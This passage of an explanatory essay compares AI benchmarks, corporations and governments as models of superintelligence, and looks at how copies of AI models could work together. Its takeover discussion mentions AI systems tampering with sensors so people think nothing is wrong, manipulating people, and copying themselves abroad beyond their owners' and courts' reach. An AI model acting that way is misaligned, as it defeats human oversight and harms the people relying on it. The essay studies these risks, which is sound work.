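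Critics have mostly objected to adding up the points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also rejects the simple average, which lets strengths make up for severe weaknesses. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero, because both score zero on memory storage, and the total would no longer show the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the weights are a choice and the total could mislead, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

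In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also favour a profile. Theirs covers ten mental faculties, which they would test with tasks kept secret from developers.

A profile still assumes that the human categories suit machines. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI, explains that a test can compare two groups only if it measures the same thing in both, a requirement called *measurement invariance*. Reciting a list of forty words backwards shows good memory in a person, but a program may manage it only because the words are still in its input. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four of the human categories in their data on models, but found just one group of related abilities, which combined knowledge with reading and writing. Their tests of reasoning were weak, so this is only modest evidence that machine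 abilities divide differently from human ones.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out one clear advantage of the framework. Psychologists settled on its categories before the dispute about AI began, so a developer can't pass by choosing only the areas where its model excels. The paper also notes that covering ten areas isn't the same as coping with new conditions.

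### A measure without humans

Another approach is to drop the human standard altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. An environment can be a game, a maze or a whole world, as long as it responds to the agent's actions and gives out rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and simpler environments count for more. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

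The definition applies equally to a person, a chimpanzee and a program, and an agent scores higher by doing well in many situations. But nobody can calculate the score, because there are infinitely many environments and no procedure can find the shortest program for every one. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a usable test but acknowledged that this "is not straightforward". The weight given to each environment also depends on the programming language used to measure program length.

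Legg and Hutter's preference for simplicity is also open to doubt. They justified it by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that principle as a basis for measuring intelligence. A hospital or a chemistry laboratory takes far more than 20 bits to describe, so it would hardly affect the score. An agent could score very well by mastering simple games and still be useless in medical research. Leaving humans out makes the measure fairer to machines, but people who compare AI with a laureate want to know what it can do in the human world.

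### Success half the time

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses human performance in a more limited way. It measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks, most of them in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds with a given probability, which it calls the model's "time horizon". On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability, but only 27 minutes at 80%.

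So the model wasn't equivalent to a worker who could be left alone with a five-hour job. Even if it were equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute, errors would build up over a long task, but its 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) would be about 93 minutes. The actual figure was much lower, so the model was failing more short tasks than a steady error rate would produce, probably because some things that people do quickly are hard for it.

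*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains why such unevenness causes trouble even when average performance is high. Users can't easily see where the weak spots are, and a small change in wording may turn a success into a failure. People also make mistakes, but *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that they monitor their own work and can recover. A person who is worse than a machine at each step may therefore still be better at the whole job.

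Unreliability matters less when someone can easily check the result. A developer can run the model five times, test each program it writes, and keep one that passes. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and failures are independent, at least one of the five will succeed 97% of the time. This approach doesn't work for medical treatment plans, because a patient can't try five and keep the best one.

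### The model or the software around it

A model's score can also depend on the software used to run it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the same OpenAI model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model.

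This holds for more than one test. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared 16 combinations of model and software on 54 benchmarks. The main component, which reflected the model's ability, accounted for 67% of the variation, and a second, which reflected the software, accounted for another 10%.

The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models because it tests them all with the same software. The 99.9% score may be a better guide to what AI can accomplish in practice, because customers use models together with software. Neither corresponds exactly to a person's score. It would be fair to let an accountant use a spreadsheet in a test, but a person playing an unfamiliar game also decides for herself what to write down and what to ignore. In the second test, OpenAI's engineers had done some of this work in advance. If they have to do it again for each new kind of task, the model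 is less like a versatile person than 99.9% suggests, but if the same features work everywhere, the distinction hardly matters to users.

### If the gaps close

An optimist about machine ability can reply that these weaknesses are temporary, and recent results support this. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable beyond that length. Anyone who took a particular weakness as proof that machines can't match people would have had to change their mind several times.

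Reliability is improving as well. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would grow to 4 hours 49 minutes in a little over 14 months. But if the 50% horizon doubles at the same pace, it will still be about ten times as long as the 80% horizon. Models would then handle much longer tasks but remain just as uneven at the limit of their ability.

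New tests may also reveal gaps that nobody had thought to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series. A preview version of the same model scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. Both tests were meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, and someone who saw only the first result could reasonably have thought the model was close to human level.

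The scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use stops at the level of a highly proficient adult, so full marks in all ten of their areas would not show how far a model exceeds human ability. A machine that reads a hundred times faster than a person gets the same point for reading speed as a fast human reader. Since machine abilities are so uneven, most would probably pass the human level long before the weakest reached it. A model that at least matched a Nobel laureate at everything would therefore be far better than her at many things, and her career would be a poor guide to what it could do.

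There is also no good unit for measuring how far a machine's ability exceeds a human's. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares researchers' combined scores for AI models to IQ scores, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. We can count how many proofs a machine finds in a week or how often its treatments work, but "ten times as smart as a laureate" has no agreed meaning.

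## Whether corporations and states are already superintelligent

Organisations may be a better guide to advanced AI than any individual is, because they already do intellectual work that no one person could. No Boeing engineer could design an airliner alone, for example. Companies also pursue goals, such as profit, that differ from what most people care about. If organisations count as superintelligent, people have lived alongside superintelligence for generations and can study its effects.

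Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* finds this record mostly reassuring. It calls corporations "sociopaths" that have done great damage but have also been "a great force for good in the world". The same resemblance alarms others. Katja Grace uses it more narrowly, to test the standard argument that AI threatens human survival.

### Replacing "AI system" with "corporation"

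Grace takes the standard argument and rewrites it so that it is about corporations:

1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is valuable.
2. Its goals are likely to be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Safe goals are hard to find, and nobody has a procedure for giving a corporation exactly the goal they intend. Dangerous goals are easy to find, because a company that seeks only revenue may be useful for years before it has the power to seek revenue at everyone else's expense.
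3. Corporations with bad goals could take control of the future from humans. They might do it quickly, through some new technology or strategy, or slowly, by gathering money and influence.
4. So the future will very likely be bad.

A few of the supporting reasons, such as those about how machine learning works, don't apply to corporations, but Grace thinks the argument doesn't need them. The premises then look about as plausible for corporations as for AI. Corporations cause real problems, but hardly anyone expects them to wipe out humanity. An argument that "proves too much" in this way must have a false premise or a gap.

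Grace expects people to answer that corporations are made of humans, or aren't smart enough, or aren't coherent enough. Any of these may be right, but then anyone making the original argument has to include that point and show that AI differs from corporations in that respect. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could conclude that it is overwhelmingly likely.

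Corporations also have too short a history to test the argument's conclusion, which is about the long run. Limited companies became common only after the middle of the nineteenth century, so the record so far shows only that corporations are not quickly fatal. The AI researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who replied to Grace, think economic competition could eventually lead to very bad outcomes, though much more slowly than progress in AI could.

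### How single-minded companies are

The first premise depends on what "goal-directed" means. Grace distinguishes a *utility maximiser*, which always does whatever best serves a fixed goal, from what she calls a *pseudo-agent*, which pushes towards a goal without taking every opportunity to reach it. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees by switching the heating on and off. Something closer to a maximiser might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to guarantee that temperature. Grace argues that economic pressure may favour useful pseudo-agents. The second premise, however, requires something close to a maximiser, because only a maximiser has a reason to seize everything.

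Companies are clearly pseudo-agents. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, from a website that explained AI alignment, points out that a company's staff don't all pursue the same goals. An executive may pass up a crime that would profit the company because she could go to prison. Even if a company gained from assassinating a rival's chief executive, most of the profit would go to people who hadn't risked a murder charge.

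Jenner and Treutlein reply that danger doesn't require a maximiser. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective. If the objective is something humanity can't yet do, such as preventing all disease, the system has to find new ways of doing it. They expect most of those ways to involve steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. Companies sometimes achieve things nobody has achieved before without needing to take over the world. But the people who choose a company's methods reject most of the monstrous ones without considering them, and an AI would do the same only if its training had given it similar limits.

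The second premise is partly true of companies. Tobacco firms sold a product they knew was killing their customers. But even a tobacco company's goals can differ only so much from human ones. Arbital compares such a company with a *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible. A company can't act without its directors, employees and shareholders, who would all object to being killed.

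Grace thinks that an AI's values might also end up close to human ones, because AI can learn them from examples. Image generators trained on photographs of faces, for example, almost never leave out the nose. Jenner and Treutlein answer that producing another typical face is easier than producing the best possible one. If a program searches for the image that a face detector scores highest, the result doesn't look like a face. They worry about AI systems that behave well in ordinary cases but go badly wrong in others, for instance by tampering with sensors so that people think nothing is wrong.

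Companies have done something similar. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. University researchers discovered the excess pollution by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment. Regulators then investigated, and courts sent some of those responsible to prison. So a powerful organisation can cheat on the measure people use to control it, but here outsiders found a check the company hadn't prepared for.

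People who are reassured by the example of companies also assume that profit is a decent proxy for what customers want. In the discussion of Jenner and Treutlein's reply, one commenter said that companies and states already outwit him now and then, but that he is still much better off than someone in the Stone Age. The answer was that a proxy may work well up to a point and then fail. An advertiser who is slightly better at persuasion may help people find things they like, but one who could persuade anyone of anything would not need to offer a good product.

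### What a company can do better than its best employee

Jenner and Treutlein think corporations and AI differ most on the third premise. A corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because it consists of a fairly small number of people who only partly share its aims and find it hard to coordinate. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, or roughly one in every 4,000 people.

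Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, explains that specialisation gives an organisation such as SpaceX a wider range of skills than any one rocket engineer has. But on a problem that belongs to one speciality, the company is only about as good as its best specialist.

A company can also ask many people for ideas and choose the best one. Miles tested this with a simple model in which the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The table shows the average quality of the best idea if each person suggests one.

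| People suggesting ideas | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | about 228 |

Miles's own simulation gave lower figures, such as 135 for a thousand people, but showed the same pattern. Going from a thousand people to everyone on Earth adds about as much as going from one person to a thousand. A single mind whose ordinary ideas were worth 165 would do as well as the thousand people together.

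Miles thinks even this is too generous to companies. People with similar training tend to have similar ideas, so extra people add less than they do in the model. Someone also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to an expert commentator but turned out to be very strong. Miles argues that a company playing Go would almost certainly have rejected that move if an employee had suggested it. A company's strategy therefore can't be much better than its managers' judgment.

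Speed has a similar limit. Miles distinguishes *throughput*, the amount of work finished in a given time, from *latency*, the time it takes to finish one piece of work. Posting a disk full of data has high throughput and high latency, because a lot of data arrives at once but only after several days. Companies also have high throughput and high latency. They can add up a long list of numbers quickly by giving each person a part of it, but they can't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the last. Miles thinks companies' slow reactions are a large part of why governments can control them, whereas AI could have both high throughput and low latency.

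Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, corporations come closest to the collective one. AISafety.info, a site that introduces AI safety to newcomers, agrees, and guesses that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity. Its article drew the objection that ordinary minds, if organised cleverly enough, might achieve the same depth of thought, or even speed. Nobody has tested this, and Einstein needed a friend, Marcel Grossmann, to show him the geometry he used. The objection is more plausible for depth than for speed, because each person still thinks at human speed, however they are organised.

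*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* points out that organisations try to become more intelligent by hiring analysts and buying software to make better decisions. If improving one's own intelligence led to an intelligence explosion, we might expect to have seen one already. But the main component of a company is the human brain, which the company can't redesign. Arbital adds that companies that try to improve how they think often end up with more bureaucracy. An AI company can change its models much more than Boeing can change its engineers, so the lack of an explosion among ordinary companies is weak evidence about whether AI could cause one.

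### Kasparov against the World

Both Miles and Arbital cite a chess game to show how hard it is to combine people's intelligence. In 1999, a Microsoft gaming site let anyone with an internet connection join a team called the World and play against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part.

Each side had about a day per move. Four strong young players recommended moves to the World, and its members analysed them on a public message board. The team then voted and played the move with the most votes. On the tenth move, the World tried a new idea from one of the advisers, Irina Krush, a 15-year-old former US women's champion. Kasparov later said he had lost control of the game at that point. He won after 62 moves and four months, but said he had never put so much effort into a game.

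Most of the World team's strength seems to have come from Krush and a much smaller group who analysed the position carefully. If pooling players simply added up their ability, 50,000 people should have beaten Kasparov easily. Voting also made the team vulnerable. On the 58th move, Krush's recommendation didn't reach the voters in time, and they chose a move that made Kasparov's task easier.

The game also shows that organisation can help. Krush would have been a clear underdog against Kasparov on her own, but with other people's analysis she helped to give him one of his hardest games. The result is imprecise evidence, because players could use chess programs, Kasparov could read the World's public discussions, and it was only one game. Still, an enormous team failed to beat Kasparov, while IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten him in a six-game match at normal speed in 1997.

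Chess suits a single mind unusually well because each move has to fit into one plan, whereas designing an airliner is much easier to divide among many people. Grace's third premise depends on which of these a struggle for power resembles. According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and companies often seem less strategic than their chief executives. But a struggle for power also involves building weapons, collecting information and winning supporters, all of which a large organisation can divide among its members.

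### Instrumental efficiency

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* offers a stricter test of whether something is superintelligent. An agent is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if its strategy always serves its goals at least as well as any strategy you can think of. If you think you've found a better plan for such an agent, you must have overlooked something.

A modern chess program has this property relative to an ordinary player. If it makes a move that looks foolish, the player should assume that the move is good and that he has misunderstood the position. *Epistemic efficiency* is the same idea applied to beliefs. An agent has it if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. The prices of heavily traded shares come close, since almost nobody can reliably predict a 10% change over the next month. The prices may still be wrong, but outsiders can't predict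 in which direction.

Arbital argues that companies fail the first test. Outsiders often think they know how a company could make more money, and sometimes they are right. A company's share price may jump when it replaces its chief executive. Microsoft's rose about 7% in August 2013 when Steve Ballmer announced he would retire. Investors may think for years that a company is making a mistake, but they can't profit from correcting it unless they control the company. So a company's share price may be efficient even though its decisions aren't. A comment on AI Impacts' page about human groups makes the same argument almost word for word and concludes that corporations are not superintelligences.

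Efficiency matters to Grace's argument because people control organisations partly by thinking of things the organisations missed, as the researchers who tested Volkswagens on the road did. Such a check would work against an agent that was efficient relative to all of humanity only if the agent had no way to prevent it.

A reply on Arbital's page objects that an agent can be dangerous long before it is efficient in everything. It says that the usual concern is about systems smarter than humans in some ways, and that no important threshold for safety or economic value lies at being smarter in every way. Today's AI systems fail the efficiency test too, since programmers often spot their mistakes. Companies' lack of efficiency therefore shows that they aren't superintelligent in the strongest sense, but it can't by itself explain why they are less dangerous than AI that also makes mistakes.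 The same reply recommends imagining AI as an idealised corporation rather than an idealised human, because this misleads people less.

In reply to the comment, AI Impacts said that efficiency is relative. A company may be inefficient compared with a market, which draws on many more people, but efficient compared with one customer. History may therefore contain cases in which a group of people tried to limit a future institution that would be able to outthink them. Constitutions are obvious candidates. The Americans who drafted theirs in 1787 couldn't foresee what a government of more than 300 million people would do, but they divided its powers and required elections, and these limits mostly still hold. Germany's 1919 constitution also had elections and a list of rights, but it let the president suspend many of those rights in an emergency, and in 1933 Hitler's government used that power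 to destroy its opponents.

Both documents relied on officials and citizens to enforce them, so they are useful evidence about how people can write rules for a more capable institution, but weaker evidence about what happens when the institution no longer needs people to carry out its orders.

### Governments as the better comparison

Another reply to Grace accepts the comparison with organisations but objects to the choice of corporations, because governments are much more powerful. In 2024 the US federal government spent about ten times Walmart's revenue. The reply argues that if the most capable AI systems pose the greatest risk, we should look at the most capable organisations too.

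Governments have a much worse record. They hold roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads and have come close to using nuclear weapons several times. The Chinese government's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. Some governments have held almost total power over their citizens, though none has ruled the whole world or lasted forever. According to the reply, it is plausible but not probable that new technology could change this.

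Companies may also be safer because governments restrain them. Some companies might want nuclear weapons, but no government would let a company keep them. The East India Company shows what can happen when a company has an army. By the early nineteenth century, it had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army, and ruled much of India. It kept collecting taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1770, in which millions may have died. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773, but the British state didn't take over its territories until 1858.

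This weakens Grace's claim that the argument proves too much. The premises are partly right about organisations, which have seized power and caused immense harm when nobody could stop them. But humanity survived these organisations too, so the argument still overstates its conclusion unless something about AI makes it more dangerous than they are. The reply claims only that anyone learning from organisations should include governments, not that governments settle the matter.

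### Chiang and Stross on machines that already exist

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI told to pick strawberries. As it improves itself, it might decide to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology companies already behave this way, growing as fast as they can and crushing their competitors. He argued that their leaders fear such an AI because they imagine it will be like them. In a passage quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017), he wrote that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

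Chiang says the strawberry-picking AI lacks *insight*, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing makes sense. He thinks companies lack it too, even though their employees have it, because companies don't reward employees for using it. Governments therefore have to supply that judgment by regulating companies.

Stross made a similar comparison in *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk he gave in Leipzig in December 2017. According to Boing Boing (2017), he described corporations as "slow AIs" that put one kind of growth above every moral consideration, and he too thought business leaders were projecting their fear of companies onto computers. Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, says Stross's comparison between companies and the paperclip maximiser changed how he thought about the subject.

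The comparison has some force as a criticism of companies. When an organisation rewards people for raising one number, they stop attending to what the number leaves out, as happened at Volkswagen and the tobacco companies. But Chiang and Stross overstate how single-minded companies are, for the reasons Arbital gives, and the comparison doesn't show that the danger from AI is imaginary.

Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) made that last point with an example from energy. Fusion power plants would resemble stars because both release energy in the same way, but it would be absurd to conclude that stars are the *real* fusion plants and that nobody will ever build the other kind. Similarly, even if Chiang is right that business leaders fear AI because they recognise themselves in it, their motives have no bearing on whether the fear is justified.

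If companies are machines with bad goals, we should worry more about AI, because it would mean that people have repeatedly built powerful things whose aims they couldn't fully control. Grace starts from almost the same description of companies but points out that we have survived them. The two views are compatible, because Chiang and Stross are mostly writing about harm and Grace about extinction. All three leave open how much of our survival we owe to restraints that AI might escape.

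### Which restraints would carry over

| Restraint | How it works on organisations | Would it work on advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | Employees can refuse, resign or warn others | Only where the AI still needs people |
| Personal punishment | Managers fear prison and disgrace | On owners and developers, but perhaps not on the AI |
| Rivals | Other companies and governments can resist | Yes, if no system gets far ahead of the rest |
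| Human speed | Regulators think as fast as managers do | Probably not |
| Slow growth | A company has to hire and train people | Partly, because AI needs chips and electricity |

Human staff may be the most important of these restraints, and the hardest to replace. An employee who discovers a crime can tell a journalist, and many managers avoid committing one partly because they know this. Copies of an AI model might also report wrongdoing, but that would depend on developers successfully training them to, whereas employees' consciences form outside the company. Staff also limit an organisation by working together badly. *The UFAI among us* calls corporations good at passing information down a hierarchy but poor at passing it up. Better communication between AI systems would make an organisation more productive, but it would also remove an obstacle to harmful plans.

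Legal punishment would carry over in part to AI systems. A court can fine the company that runs an AI system, which gives its managers a reason to keep the system under control. The law already deals with dangerous machinery this way. Fines work less well if the managers don't understand what the system is doing, or if the damage is greater than the company could pay for. AI Impacts notes that a fence can keep people in but is less reliable with software. A system that copied itself to computers abroad might be beyond the reach of both its owners and the courts.

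Rivalry is a harder restraint to judge. Every large company faces others of similar size, as well as governments, and all of them consist of people who think at about the same speed. Arbital argues that an AI could escape this restraint by improving itself quickly. If the second-best project were two months behind, a system that thinks much faster than humans might build an overwhelming lead in that time. If progress is more gradual, other AI systems and people using AI tools would be close enough to resist, as Grace expects. So whether this restraint survives depends mostly on the returns to intelligence and how quickly AI can improve AI.

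AI is in some ways more constrained than companies. The law lets a corporation own property, sign contracts and sue people from the day it is founded, while AI systems can't do these things in their own name. Grace points out that AI systems may also lack wages, allies and the public's trust, and that people may choose not to give them any. She expects employers to avoid systems whose motives they can't verify, at least where trust matters and the systems are only slightly better than the alternatives.

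However, an AI that runs a company could use the company's legal rights. Miles set this possibility aside by assuming that corporations don't use AI, since otherwise the comparison would be circular. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* imagines an extreme version, in which banks run by algorithms lend to companies run by algorithms, which sell their products to other such companies. The companies could open mines, build factories and make robots for one another, and the economy would appear to be growing even if no person benefited.

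Real companies are a long way from this, because people still own them and buy most of what they make. But a company can weaken the restraint its people provide without removing all of them. If AI does most of the work and a few managers approve it, fewer employees can notice a crime, and the managers may not have time to check the work. The law would still give the company the same rights it had when thousands of people could refuse to cooperate.

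## How copies of a model differ from a population of people

A company staffed by copies of one AI model would differ from a human company even if no copy were cleverer than the employee it replaced. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that most people ask how smart a single AI will be and overlook what AIs could do together because they are digital. He developed the essay with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and was only "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such companies will work.

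### Copying and pausing

A company that needs another excellent engineer has to find one, persuade her to join and wait while she learns how the company works. Patel imagines Google making a million copies of an AI equivalent of its best engineers, with their skills, judgment and unwritten knowledge. Google could spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, so it could be worth giving the AI an education that would be too expensive for one employee, such as a doctorate in every relevant field. Google could also copy a whole team that had worked well together.

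Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that companies are made of people, who can't be copied. A successful company made of AIs could duplicate itself, so its methods might spread much faster than good management does now.

Exact copying would prevent the loss of skills in Henrich's model of cumulative culture, and a single stored file could preserve even the most difficult skill. But progress in that model also depends on differences among learners. Patel cites Henrich's work when he predicts that millions of AIs will innovate far more than today's companies, but this would require the copies to try different things. Their owner could give them different instructions or further training, which would make them more like a group of human colleagues.

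A computer can also save a copy's state halfway through a job, then resume it a month later with nothing forgotten, or start fifty new copies from the saved point. A manager could then explain a project to one copy and have fifty fully briefed workers a moment later. No human organisation can do this, because each new employee needs her own explanation.

### How many copies the hardware can run

A model is easy to copy, but each copy needs computing power to run. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% of that in practice. The model uses 10^12 parameters (weights) for each token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Each parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, and each copy produces 10 tokens a second. On these assumptions, the developer could run about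 2 million copies at once.

- Available computing power: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second
- Needed by one copy: 2 × 10^12 × 10 = 2 × 10^13 operations a second
- Number of copies: 4 × 10^19 ÷ (2 × 10^13) = 2 million

Ten tokens a second is about 450 words a minute, roughly three times as fast as people talk. Two million copies running around the clock would work as many hours as 8.4 million people working 40 hours a week. The developer could instead run 200,000 copies at 100 tokens a second for the same total output. Running each copy faster leaves less computing power for other copies, so Amodei's millions of copies at up to 100 times human speed would need far more hardware or a much smaller model.

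Two million is an upper bound because the calculation ignores memory. While a copy works, the chips have to store a running record of the text it has read and written, called the KV cache, which grows with every token. Suppose this record takes 10 gigabytes for a copy working on a long document, and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. The 100,000 chips then have room for at most 800,000 such copies, even with no weights stored. Copies on the same group of chips can share one set of weights, but a trillion weights at one byte each would fill more than twelve chips. Memory has to hold all of a model's weights, even though many models use only a small fraction of them for any one token.

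Dividing a job between copies can save some of this memory. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) explains that an agent doing five separate subtasks in a row still stores the text of the first four when it reaches the fifth. If five agents worked in parallel, each would store only the text of its own subtask.

Patel writes that an extra copy of a top engineer would cost "pennies". That may be true of making the copy, but running a million engineers would occupy half of the 100,000 chips in this example, even with unlimited memory. He also suggests that Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing for an AI chief executive that could simulate the results of many strategies before choosing one. Chips used for that couldn't also run engineers. Because chips would be limited, a company of AIs would still have to decide where its best workers were most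 useful.

### Sharing what one copy has learned

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks digital systems have a great advantage in passing on knowledge. A brain's connections are useful only in that brain. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes his description of learning that is tied to one brain as "mortal", because "it dies with the hardware". A student can learn by imitating a teacher, but in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

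Digital copies can share what they learn in three steps:

1. Many copies start with the same weights, and each studies different data.
2. Each works out how it would change its weights to absorb what it has seen.
3. The copies exchange these proposed changes, and all of them apply the average.

When copies of a model learn from different data and then combine their weight changes, they end up with identical weights, and each has learned from data it never saw. In CEOInterviews' interview excerpt *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits this way. A written sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits. The abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* calls digital copies "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

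These figures measure how much data the copies exchange, not how much they learn. Many of the weights may hardly change, and different copies may propose the same changes. Developers also mostly use this method during training and usually leave the weights fixed afterwards, so a copy that solves a problem for one customer doesn't automatically teach the copies serving everyone else. Copies at work mostly share what they find by writing it down, as people do, though they read and write much faster than people.

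Averaging weights works well only if the copies remain similar. Two separately trained networks may use the same weight for unrelated purposes, and their average can be useless. Such networks can still learn by imitating each other's outputs, a method called distillation. Hinton's *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021) discusses distillation between parts of a single network, where it is less effective than sharing weights but doesn't require the parts to receive the same kind of input. One form of distillation began as an analogy with how scientists learn from each other. AIs that had become very different specialists might therefore have to teach one another somewhat as people do.

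### Merging many workers into one

Patel takes shared learning much further. He imagines a central AI modelled on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that keeps sending out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbing what they learn. The real Pichai depends on meetings, summaries and filtered reports, while the AI version might learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision. Its copies could also replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, so that one mind's strategy guided the whole company.

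Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", because AIs could pass their internal states to each other without putting them into words. Nobody has built a company like this. Even if every message arrived intact, the central AI would have to decide which of millions of experiences to attend to. Patel partly concedes this in a footnote, suggesting that AIs may do better to keep communicating in short symbols, because compressing information forces them to work out what matters.

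He also claims that such a company would have no *principal-agent problem*, where employees may pursue their own interests instead of their employer's. Later he expects this problem to get worse between the AIs and the shareholders, because the AIs would know everything about the business and the shareholders would know almost nothing. So the claim covers only conflicts inside the company, and it assumes that copies of one model will want the same things.

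### Why groups slow down as they grow

A group of *n* people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who could talk to each other. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed a huge software project at IBM, used this to help explain why adding people to a late project makes it later. The new people also need training, which takes time from those who already know the work.

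If every manager supervises ten people, an organisation with a thousand workers needs 111 managers on three levels but only 1,110 lines of reporting. However, a message may lose some of its content at each level.

Copies of a model avoid some of the work that people must do to coordinate. They already share a vocabulary and methods, and an operator can duplicate a copy that has been briefed instead of training a new worker. But once they start work, they see different things, and each has to read what the others report. If a thousand copies each send everyone a message of 100 tokens, every copy has to read 99,900 tokens, about as much as a full-length book. Together they read nearly 100 million tokens. They read quickly, but the reading costs money, and the important message may be hard to notice among the other 998.

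The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because organising work internally can cost less than arranging it through the market. Patel infers that AI companies will grow much larger than human ones, since their internal costs will be lower. He still doubts that one company would absorb the whole economy, because a company that plans everything internally needs profits and losses to find out when its plans are wrong.

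### Experiments with teams of agents

An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually with software tools. Several experiments have measured what happens when agents work together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Each team was limited to the same total computation as a single agent, so any benefit had to come from working together rather than from extra computation.

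They tried four kinds of team. In *independent* teams, agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers. *Centralised* teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work. In *decentralised* teams, every agent could talk to every other, and *hybrid* teams combined a coordinator with some direct conversation. The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team compared with a single agent.

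| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Everyday office work | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

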